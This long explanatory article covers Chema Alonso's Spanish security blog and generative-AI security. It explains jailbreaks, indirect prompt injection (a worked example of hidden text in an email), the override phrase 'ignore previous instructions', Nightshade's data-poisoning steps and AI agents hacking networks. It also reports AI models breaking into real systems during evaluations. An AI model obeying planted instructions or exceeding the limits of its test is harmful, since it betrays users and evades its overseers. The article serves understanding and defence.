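# Chema Alonso's blog "Un informático en el lado del mal" and generative AI security

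## The blog, its author and its turn to generative AI

*Un informático en el lado del mal* ("A computer scientist on the side of evil"), or *El lado del mal* for short, is the personal blog of Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher and technology executive. Alonso has kept it since the mid-2000s, writing mainly in Spanish, and was still adding posts in December 2026. The line under the title describes it only as a personal blog about the author's "things". The description that Alonso attached to *LightShed versus NightShade & Glaze* (2025) lists its subjects as cybersecurity, AI, innovation, technology, comics and personal matters.

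The blog's subject matter has changed more than Alonso or his blogging habits have. In 2010 he was writing about network scanners, the black-market price of passports and table football. By 2025 the blog also covered generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large amounts of data.

### The author

The oldest topic in Alonso's work is SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their data in a database. Programs send requests to a database in a language called SQL. To look up a user by name, a poorly written login page pastes whatever the visitor typed into its request. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a piece of SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command. The attack works because the page doesn't keep data separate from instructions. In Cloudflare TV's *From SQL Injection to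 Cloudflare VP*, an interview from March 2026, Alonso says his hacking career began with a 1998 paper on the technique. The blog's sidebar still included a book on SQL injection in December 2026.

Alonso founded the consultancy Informática 64 in 1999, according to *Chema Alonso*, his speaker biography for the mobile industry trade fair MWC Barcelona. There he and his colleagues worked on FOCA, a program that exploits metadata, the information a file carries about itself, such as who made it and with what software. FOCA downloads the documents an organisation has put on the web, extracts their metadata and any links inside them, and uses these to build a picture of the organisation's internal network. Security testers use it at the start of a job, before they attack anything.

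In June 2013 the telecoms group Telefónica set up a cybersecurity unit, ElevenPaths, which took over staff from Informática 64, and made Alonso its chief executive. He joined the group's executive committee in 2016 as chief data officer and later became chief digital officer. MWC Barcelona credits him with 14 years on the committee, which cannot be right for someone who joined Telefónica in 2013 and left in 2025. (Alonso did spend 14 years as a Microsoft "MVP", the company's award for outside experts, so the number may have strayed from there.)

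Since August 2025 Alonso has been a vice president of Cloudflare and its head of international development. His job is to drive the cloud and security company's expansion abroad, according to TelcoTitans' *Telefónica’s ex-digital chief Alonso joins cybersecurity player Cloudflare*. He therefore writes about attacks while working for a company that sells defences, which gives him a commercial interest when a post concerns its markets.

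### How Alonso writes

El lado del mal already had a settled style by the summer of 2010. Alonso posted every day in the eleven days to 31 August, and twice on the 24th. The last of these twelve posts, *Ekoparty 6th* (2010), was about a hacker conference in Buenos Aires. This is a small sample of a blog this old, but it includes most of the types of post he writes.

The technical posts are demonstrations. On 27 August Alonso published the second of three instalments on getting more out of FOCA than its default settings allow. It concerns DNS servers, which translate between names and network addresses. FOCA can query a DNS server about a range of internal addresses using PTR records, which give the name belonging to an address. But it does so automatically only for ranges in which it has already found at least one internal address, so it skips other ranges even when the tester knows or suspects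 that the organisation uses them.

Alonso's solution is for the tester to make an office document containing a hyperlink to an address in the desired range and add it to the FOCA project by hand. FOCA routinely reads the links in documents, so it records the address as a discovery. The tester then selects and starts the search by address range, and FOCA works through the entire range. Four numbered screenshots show the process, from the doctored spreadsheet to the results. Alonso admits that the trick stands in for a feature that FOCA ought to have. The strength of these posts is that readers can check them, and anyone with FOCA could repeat this exercise in a few minutes.

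Guest authors use the same format. Three days later, a contributor who signs as Manu "The Sur" began a three-part introduction to Maltego, a program that gathers information about a target and draws it as a map. The instructions require little prior knowledge and include a picture for each stage. The reader registers, opens a new graph, drags a "domain" onto it, enters the FBI's web domain as an example and right-clicks to choose which searches to run.

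Alonso's news commentary is looser. When IBM's security researchers counted 4,396 newly discovered software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2010, he reported the main figures, including that 71% of the critical ones still had no patch. He ended by predicting that everyone would soon spend 23 hours a day patching and the remaining hour online, terrified. Another post discussed an Argentine court case in which a model had sued Google and Yahoo! for indexing harmful content about her, won, and then lost on appeal. Alonso tentatively argued the case against the search engines, asking how soon removed material would reappear at another address, given how fast they index. He suggested that they could use image recognition and text signatures to catch it when it returned, but admitted that he had no fully formed opinion and added in a postscript, "No vuelvo a postear sin desayunar primero"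 ("I'm not posting again without having breakfast first").

Nearly everything on the blog is in the first person, and Alonso signs his posts "Saludos Malignos!", roughly "Evil greetings!". Manu "The Sur" ends the Maltego instalment without this sign-off. Alonso also argues the awkward side of a question in the character of "Maligno", as he did against the search engines.

Alonso's other posts that August covered community news. He announced a table football championship for hackers, listed the courses and conferences open for registration (several of them his own) and reported progress on a pin-up calendar for which security researchers had volunteered to pose. Technical material is mixed in with jokes and event notices, and the posts vary widely in how much evidence they offer. The FOCA instalment demonstrates a result, while the post on search engines explores an idea informally.

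### Language models and prompts

The AI posts assume some knowledge of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to continue text. During training, the model receives an enormous number of passages and predicts the next word, or part of a word, in each one. After every prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable.

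In use, the model applies the same ability repeatedly. Given the words "La capital de Francia es", it computes a probability for every piece of text in its vocabulary and assigns "París" a high one. The software selects a piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer version. An answer of several paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds. Developers also train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is why it replies to a question instead of, say, continuing with more questions.

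The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and the user may see only part of it. A company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own instructions before the customer's question, and the application may add a web page, an email or a file. The model receives all this as one sequence of text. This is familiar to someone who came into security through SQL injection, where data and instructions are also mixed, and the attack on models has a similar name, prompt injection.

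A probable continuation can also be false, in which case it is usually called a hallucination. In December 2022, the original version of ChatGPT gave different made-up answers in Spanish and English when a user asked for the highest capital city in Europe. According to Cloudflare TV, Google's Gemini model once generated a false claim that Alonso had spent time in jail.

Image generators are the other branch of generative AI that the blog covers. They learn from collections of pictures, often with captions, and produce new pictures from a user's written description, which is also called a prompt.

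### Dating the turn to AI

Alonso's turn to generative AI can be dated only roughly, to between August 2010 and July 2025. None of the August 2010 posts described above is about generative AI. A July 2025 headline mentions it in a subtitle that translates as "The copyright war that poisons images against GenAI".

The most likely turning point is November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 100 million active users within two months, according to Acelera pyme, a Spanish public programme for small businesses. Alonso commented on security news so often in 2010 that he probably wrote about the release too, but this is a guess based on his habits, and no post from that winter was available to confirm it.

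Alonso worked on AI before chatbots were widely known. He had been the Telefónica group's chief data officer since 2016 and, according to MWC Barcelona, led AI and big data projects there. The blog may well have covered other kinds of AI before language models. These facts fit a gradual change that ChatGPT then accelerated at least as well as they fit a sudden one.

In September 2025 Alonso interviewed Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. He posted an English transcript on the 12th and a Spanish translation two days later, titled *Entrevista con Meredith Whittaker, Presidente de Signal. Transcripción y traducción al Español* (El lado del mal, 2025). He kept to his old habits, opening with a memory of sharing wine with Signal's founder in Buenos Aires and Norway, numbering the questions, captioning the figures and signing off with "evil greetings".

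Four of the nine questions bring in AI, although Signal is a messaging service. The first is about how Whittaker came to worry about the technology. She says that building large measurement systems taught her that data are always partial. When machine learning took off in the early 2010s, she doubted that the data could support what companies were claiming for their models, and outsiders could not check. She still thinks it is risky for a society to trust the output of a closed system whose owners have their own interests.

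The conversation gets closest to security when it turns to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser. Alonso raises them as a threat to the device itself. Whittaker is concerned about agents that operating system makers build into their products. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but each phone has to show them to its owner in readable form, and an agent with broad access to the phone could read them there. The messages would then no longer be private, even though the encryption was intact. Signal proposes a simple switch that developers of any app could use to block agents from accessing its data.

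Alonso doesn't press Whittaker on any of this, so the interview is a weak test of her arguments. His own opinions show in how he words the questions. He remarks that people who refuse the terms for the AI in their operating system lose many of the functions of their phone or computer. In the eighth question Alonso, who had joined Cloudflare the month before, assumes that language models consume web content and destroy the traffic publishers depended on. Whittaker agrees that the open web will die without a significant change of course, though she says she has not studied the matter in depth.

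In March 2026 Alonso spoke on Cloudflare TV about automated chains of attacks that run around the clock and AI agents that compete in capture-the-flag contests, where players hack into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. By December 2026 two books on AI and hacking were near the top of the blog's sidebar, above older ones on web technologies and SQL injection. AI also appeared in the title of Alonso's post on encryption, *Despídete de RSA y muévete a la Criptografía Post-AI cuanto antes* (2026) ("Say goodbye to RSA and move to post-AI cryptography as soon as possible"). RSA is one of the most widely used encryption methods.

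## What the blog and its books teach about attacks on and with language models

The blog's sidebar features two AI books. *Hacking IA: Jailbreak, Prompt Injection, Hallucinations & Unalignment* covers attacks on AI models, and *Hacking & Pentesting con Inteligencia Artificial* ("Hacking and pentesting with artificial intelligence") covers using such models to attack other systems. Pentesting, short for penetration testing, means breaking into an organisation's systems with its permission to find the weaknesses before a criminal does.

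Both books come from 0xWord, a Spanish publisher of technical security books linked to Alonso. In the links in Alonso's sidebar, 0xWord's old SQL injection book is number 25, the pentesting book is 245 and *Hacking IA* is 251. If the numbers follow the order of publication, the pentesting book, which covers attacking with AI, came slightly before *Hacking IA*, which covers attacks on AI.

### The four failures in the title of *Hacking IA*

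A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so it is likely to refuse similar requests. A jailbreak presents a request for the same material in a form too different from those examples to trigger a refusal.

That form can be an ordinary request. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the security researcher Katie Moussouris on the "jailbreak" that had led the US government to put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 under export controls. Moussouris confirmed that it amounted to asking the model to fix some code. Programmers routinely make that request, so an AI developer could hardly train a model to refuse it.

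Prompt injection is text that makes an application's language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. According to the Spanish consultancy Paradigma Digital, a jailbreak attacks the model directly, while prompt injection is an attempt to insert text into the instructions that a system works from. The victim usually differs too. Someone who types a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, whereas the user of an application under prompt injection may not know anything is wrong.

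In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Approving candidates is part of the tool's job, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop this attack, even if the model can resist every known jailbreak.

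Language models can hallucinate without being attacked. Gemini's false story about Alonso and jail probably arose because writing about famous hackers often mentions arrests and prison. This makes "jail" a likely word near a hacker's name, and a model that predicts text without checking it can attach the word to the wrong hacker.

A hacking book has good reason to cover hallucination, because criminals can exploit it. A chapter from the technical publisher Manning classifies hallucination as unintentional misuse, separate from jailbreaks and prompt injection, but it also lists an attack that relies on it, called "slopsquatting". Programmers build software partly from ready-made packages that they download by name. A model that writes code sometimes invents a plausible package name. An attacker who notices this can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for a programmer to follow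 the model's advice.

The book uses "unalignment", usually called misalignment in English, to mean that a model behaves differently from what its makers intended. Unlike hallucination, it is a problem with what the model does, and every statement the model makes along the way may be true. It also doesn't require an outsider to provoke it, as jailbreaks and prompt injection do.

It may be relevant that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, as *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. *El modelo de IA de Google hackeó a tres empresas* ("Google's AI model hacked three companies"; Bhuiyan, 2026) covered the story in Spanish. The testers had presumably asked the models to hack different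 systems. A break-in like this can happen because a misaligned model ignores the limits of its test, but an obedient model can also cause one if the tester fails to seal off the test.

### An email with an instruction in it

When an attacker has no access to an AI system and simply writes something that it will later process, security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. The CV was one case. An assistant that summarises email is another, and a harmless version shows the mechanism:

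1. A software company builds the assistant and gives it a standing instruction to summarise the user's email in three sentences.
2. A supplier writes to Marta, who uses the assistant, to say that her chairs will arrive on Tuesday instead of Monday. Under the signature, in white letters on a white background, the supplier has added a sentence asking any AI that reads the message to end its summary with a recipe for lemon cake.
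3. Marta clicks "summarise". The application copies the text of the email and places it after the standing instruction. The copy has no colours, so the hidden sentence now looks like all the others.
4. The model receives a single piece of text containing two requests, one from the software company and one from the supplier. Its training has made it likely to do what requests in a prompt ask.
5. The model generates its answer piece by piece. If the supplier's request has enough influence on the probabilities, Marta learns that her chairs are late and then how many lemons to buy.

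The attack may well fail, because developers train their models to resist crude instructions like this one, and many models would ignore it. But a supplier can reword the sentence and send another email, and only one version has to work.

Marta would notice a cake recipe, but she probably wouldn't notice if the hidden sentence had been an instruction to give the delivery day as Thursday. An attack can do more harm when the assistant has tools, for example to send messages or open files. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to those tools and ask what the worst result would be.

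### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The email attack and SQL injection on a login page both work because a program pastes a stranger's text next to its own instructions. But the fix for SQL injection is a poor guide to fixing the email attack.

SQL injection has a proper remedy, the parameterised query. The login page first sends the database a command with a gap in it, in effect "find the user whose name is ___", and then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The command is already fixed by then, so the database treats the text as a name. If the visitor types a quotation mark and some SQL, the database searches for a user with that name and finds no match.

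A language model has no such gap to fill. David C's central point is that a model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, and doesn't process instructions and data differently. A developer can help by putting labels around the email to mark it as data. But the labels are also text, and they work only because training has made the model likely to treat what they enclose as data.

David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect a cure. He has met many security professionals with web application experience who make this mistake, and Alonso's older readers probably include many of them. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its operator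 has to limit the damage instead.

His argument is convincing for the models in use today, though he says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The history of SQL injection is also worrying. The hacker magazine *Phrack* published an early description of the technique in 1998, which may be the paper that Alonso credits with starting his career. SQL injection had a known remedy, yet according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

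### How well the defences have held

In August 2025 the American security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that no AI agent was secure against these attacks and that nobody knew how to defend one. Tests from that autumn largely support this. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study in which researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against attacks that did not adapt.

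The outlook was little better in June 2026, when Willison quoted researchers who had studied "role confusion", in which a model is wrong about whose text it is processing. They found that an edit a human reader would barely see could completely change the role the model assigned to a passage. They expected defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models gained a real ability to tell the roles apart.

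Filters for suspicious phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways. David C also advises caution about any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection completely. He recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces.

The more promising defences restrict what a model can do after an attack has succeeded. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who emails Marta has no right to send messages from her account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to send any while handling the stranger's email.

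The other paper in Willison's post, from Meta, proposes a similar rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted text, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The phone agents that Whittaker described to Alonso could easily have all three, since they would read messages from strangers, see private conversations and act on the owner's behalf.

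Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich proposed a more elaborate design in 2025, the nearest thing to a parameterised query. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, so an instruction in the email can't add a step to it. Marta's summary might still contain the cake recipe, because the second model writes it, but the email could not make the assistant send messages.

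All these designs make an assistant less useful. People want one that can read an email and deal with it, but the rules forbid that combination without supervision. David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Language models as attackers

In a March 2026 interview on Cloudflare TV, Alonso touched on the pentesting book's subject, AI as a hacker's tool, when he talked about capture-the-flag agents and round-the-clock attack chains. In an attack chain, each step makes the next possible. For example, an attacker might find a weak server, steal a password from it and use the password to reach the next machine.

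The boldest version of the claim is the title of the Cloudflare video with Alonso's name attached, *AI Agents Now Rank With the Top 3 Hacking Teams*. Because it is a headline, the wording may not be his. It also doesn't specify the contest or the model, and a top-three place in a student competition means something quite different from one in the final of a major conference.

Even a confirmed ranking would be limited evidence of skill at attacking real networks, because the organisers of a capture-the-flag contest hide the text for somebody to find. Unlike an attacker facing a company's network, contestants know that a solution exists and that a person has made it reachable.

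The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a more realistic test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title found their own routes and took over the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

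GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real defender might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it within those five hours.

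This is much stronger evidence than a contest ranking, but it dates from December, and Alonso was speaking in March. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The agents available in March may have excelled at contest puzzles but still struggled with a whole network. Alonso was right about where the models were heading, and they improved very quickly after he spoke.

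By late November he was making the stronger claim that AI can exploit vulnerabilities "con un solo prompt" ("with a single prompt"), according to Venegas (2026), in *Chema Alonso, hacker ético, sobre la importancia de Cloudflare*. AISI's results, published nine days later, make the claim believable for the best models with their safeguards off, in the sense that a person can start the attack and let the model continue on its own.

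Claims about attacks using AI came before evidence from real attacks. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attacks would probably grow because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Software makers had issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but Martin noted at the time that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

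Two months later the NCSC reported a "marked" increase in AI-driven attacks across sectors as attackers delegated more of their work to machines, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model run hacking tools by itself. Its developers had meant it for red teaming, in which an organisation's own testers act as attackers. Attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The framework attracting the most attention, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

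The NCSC's account fits Alonso's remark about attacks around the clock, since it describes attackers gaining speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. It gives little support to the idea of elite hacking teams made of software. The agency found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In November, an organisation that installed security updates promptly and protected its passwords was still well placed to defend itself, though it had less room for mistakes.

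The AISI test made the NCSC more worried about what comes next. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the agency warned that the progress of the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), it said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

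## Two posts examined: image poisoning in 2025 and cryptography in 2026

Alonso also uses the blog to bring other people's research and news to Spanish readers. The title of his July 2025 post names three research tools, two that protect pictures from AI training and one that removes the protection, and calls the dispute over pictures a copyright war. In the title of his December 2026 post, he advises readers to stop using the encryption method RSA as soon as possible. The comparison with the sources covers only the titles of the two posts.

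### How Glaze hides a style

An imitator can train an image generator to copy a living artist's style by downloading about 20 of the artist's works, captioning them with the artist's name and fine-tuning an existing model on them (training it a little further). *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The paper's free tool, also called Glaze, slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it, so that the imitator's model learns the wrong style.

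These models first use a feature extractor to turn each picture into numbers, called features, that describe things like objects, colours and style. Glaze relies on the fact that two pictures can look the same to a person and still have quite different features.

The tool picks a target style, for example Van Gogh's, that is fairly far from the artist's own. An AI model repaints the picture in that style. Glaze then looks for a small change to the original, δ, that brings its features as close as possible to those of the repainted version:

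minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), while keeping |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture, T the target style, Ω the repainting, Φ the feature extractor and p the limit on visible change. The original and repainted pictures show the same scene and differ mainly in style, so δ mostly changes the features that carry style. A model that trains on such pictures associates the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

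Shan and colleagues used a model based on Stable Diffusion to imitate 4 working artists and 195 historical ones, with and without Glaze on the training pictures, and asked artists to judge a sample of the results. Without Glaze, fewer than 5% of the judges considered the artist protected. With it, the figure was 93 to 94%, and it was still 87% when only a quarter of the pictures had the protection. The judges also counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, which seems fair, since buyers are unlikely to choose one over the artist's work.

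Adding noise to the pictures or compressing them didn't help the imitator much, and protection stayed above 85%. But Shan and colleagues warned that a later attack might defeat Glaze, and that Glaze couldn't protect pictures that imitators had already downloaded.

### How Nightshade poisons training data

Glaze protects one artist against people who fine-tune a model on that artist's work. Nightshade, from the same laboratory at the University of Chicago, is meant to damage the general model that a company trains for all its users. The paper *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents the tool as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to collect pictures.

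Attacks on training data usually need a lot of bad data, and image models train on hundreds of millions of pictures. But few of those pictures concern any one thing. In one popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1% are associated with the word "dog". An attacker who wants to spoil "dog" has to outweigh those pictures and closely related ones, and can ignore the rest. The attack works like this:

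1. The attacker chooses a concept to damage, such as "dog", and an unrelated one, such as "cat".
2. The attacker collects real dog pictures whose captions are strongly tied to the word "dog".
3. An open image model generates typical pictures of cats.
4. Nightshade makes small changes to each dog picture until its features resemble those of a cat picture. A person still sees a dog, and the caption still fits.
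5. The attacker posts the pictures online. A company that collects them trains its model to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats.

Shan and colleagues tested this on four models and 121 concepts. They trained one model from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to make a model draw the wrong thing most of the time. The damage also spread to related words, so asking for a "puppy" didn't avoid it. With 250 concepts poisoned, one of the models produced worse pictures overall than a generator from 2017.

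In the updating tests, the 100 poisoned pictures competed with only 100,000 clean ones. For the model trained from scratch, the attacker needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If the same ratio held for the collection of 600 million, which has some 600,000 dog pictures, spoiling "dog" would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. A large group of artists could produce that many, but a single illustrator probably couldn't.

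The filters that Shan and colleagues tried were weak. One, which checked whether each picture matched its caption, flagged 47% of the poisoned pictures and 10% of the clean ones. Removing all the flagged pictures reduced the attack's success by less than four percentage points.

### How LightShed removes the changes

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) is a much better filter. Artists must be able to download Glaze and Nightshade, so an attacker can download them too and run them on ordinary pictures to produce any number of before-and-after pairs. LightShed learns to recognize the changes from such pairs.

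*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how LightShed works. LightShed trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version) to output only the picture's protective pattern. It then calculates the pattern's entropy, a measure of how varied the pattern is. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern from it.

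This works because the changes are more regular than they look. Glaze's patterns recur from picture to picture, so the network can learn them. Martin and colleagues also found that running both tools on the same picture, as some artists do to be safe, made the traces easier to detect.

In tests on Nightshade, LightShed detected 99.98% of the poisoned pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, artists would have to post half a million poisoned pictures to get 100 past the filter. The paper's abstract gives exact figures only for detecting Nightshade, though it also calls the removal effective and reports success against Glaze.

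Removing the poison matters more than detecting it, because detection alone may give artists what they want. Shan and colleagues pointed out in the Nightshade paper that a company that recognises and discards the pictures has stopped training on them. An artist loses only if the company cleans the pictures and trains on them.

A later test casts some doubt on the cleaning. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) ran LightShed on pictures of cats protected with Mist, a similar tool, then used the cleaned pictures to teach an image model what a cat looks like. In over 85% of comparisons, people preferred the output of a model taught from unprotected pictures. The researchers, including Murtuza Jadliwala, who had also worked on LightShed, concluded that it had failed to remove Mist effectively.

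The study was small, though, with 15 participants, and it didn't cover Glaze or Nightshade. Participants showed no significant preference for the unprotected version over the one trained on uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. LightShed itself may therefore have damaged the pictures, rather than failing to remove their protection.

Pleimling and colleagues' main result is worse for artists. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with a prompt such as "Denoise the image", and this removed or weakened all six protection schemes they tried. In 2023 an imitator had little success against Glaze with simple cleaning methods, but by 2026 anyone with access to a good image model could try to remove the protection without special skills.

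According to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, version 2.1 of the tool included changes to resist a new attack, and version 2.2 followed. But an attacker can download each new version and train on it, and artists can't recall pictures that others have already copied.

TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* announced the LightShed research before its presentation at an August 2025 conference, so Alonso's July post reached Spanish readers before the talk. The timing was useful to artists, who had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists needed to know they were "still at risk".

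Alonso's phrase "copyright war" fits Nightshade better than Glaze. Companies that copy pictures for training may well be infringing copyright, and courts were considering such cases in 2025. Glaze protects an artist's style, which copyright law generally doesn't cover, so many artists had only a technical defence.

### What RSA protects

RSA depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. According to *Qué es la criptografía post-cuántica* (Muela, 2026), internet privacy has relied on problems of this type for almost half a century.

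In a tiny example, Ana chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 and a second number, 3. To send her the message 4, Luis calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Ana has a secret number, 7. She calculates 31⁷ and divides by 33, and the remainder is Luis's message, 4.

Ana worked out the 7 from the two primes. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can do the same and read her messages. Real keys commonly use a 617-digit product, known as RSA-2048, and no published method can split one on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

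Ana can also use her secret number to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the published numbers. Websites use such signatures to prove their identity, and software companies use them to show that an update is genuine. Someone who broke RSA could impersonate a bank or send out a false update, as well as read messages protected by RSA.

For years, cryptographers have been preparing to replace RSA because a large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that their designers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

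Alonso's title has "Post-AI" instead, which isn't an established term. The methods available to readers are the post-quantum ones, and nobody can promise that they will resist mathematical discoveries by AI. The blog's sidebar lists a 0xWord book, *Quantum Security*, that covers post-quantum cryptography.

### The unpublished findings

Early on 3 December 2026, US security agencies, the White House and leading technology companies warned that part of the digital world was in danger, according to Diario Junio's *Cómo afecta a tu vida la amenaza de la IA* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, recommended a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Fuentes (2026) reports in *No es ficción* that eight large technology companies backed the recommendation.

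*La NSA y ocho gigantes tech urgen a migrar* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the stated reason was "recent discoveries" by AI and that bitcoin fell 11%. Nobody had said publicly what the discoveries were, and a day later Romero noted in *Qué es la criptografía postcuántica* (2026) that the threats were still unspecified.

The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that the discoveries concerned cryptography now in use, but US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Readers had to take both the danger and the reassurance on trust.

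In *¿Dónde están esos algoritmos que descifran la criptografía postcuántica?*, Alvy (2026) was openly sceptical that AI could break RSA-2048, suggesting that there might be more fear than fact in the idea. This was reasonable, given that the warning came without evidence. However, officials would have had good reason to withhold the details even if the weakness was serious, because attackers would also benefit from them.

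Alvy also lists the eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Alonso's employer is among them, so his post isn't an independent second opinion, though the advice could still be sound.

### The published lattice results

Anthropic had published four papers on 30 November, the work of an internal Claude model, about lattice cryptography, the basis of the main replacements for RSA. The Record reported that, according to the NCSC, these results are separate from the unpublished findings.

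Lattice methods hide a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. If s is a list of secret numbers, the user publishes a table of numbers A and the result b = As + e, where e is a list of small random errors and all the arithmetic uses remainders. Anyone could find s with school algebra if there were no errors, but with errors and hundreds of unknowns the problem appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. Practical systems give A a regular structure to save space and time, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure.

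One of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time. One example of quasi-polynomial growth is n to the power log₂ n, which comes to 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,024. That is still an enormous number, but far smaller than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of an exponential method. These figures illustrate the growth rate and are not estimates of the steps needed to attack a real key.

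In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. But the group expects the attack to improve. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it was still confident in its standards.

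The two stories were easy to confuse that week. Alvy asks in the headline where the algorithms that break post-quantum cryptography are, but the summary below it is about RSA-2048, the older kind of cryptography. RexMolón's *Anthropic y la criptografía poscuántica* explained in Spanish why the lattice attack doesn't threaten the internet today. Someone who mixed up the stories might have wrongly concluded that the replacements for RSA were broken and that it was safer to stay with RSA.

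### Is the advice to leave RSA sound?

The official responses support Alonso's advice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography even after seeing the new attack, and NIST's confidence in the post-quantum methods means that there are usable replacements. The old methods are also known to be vulnerable to quantum computers, so switching would make sense even if the unpublished findings turned out to be minor.

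The urgency is harder to judge. On 5 December, after Alonso's post, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

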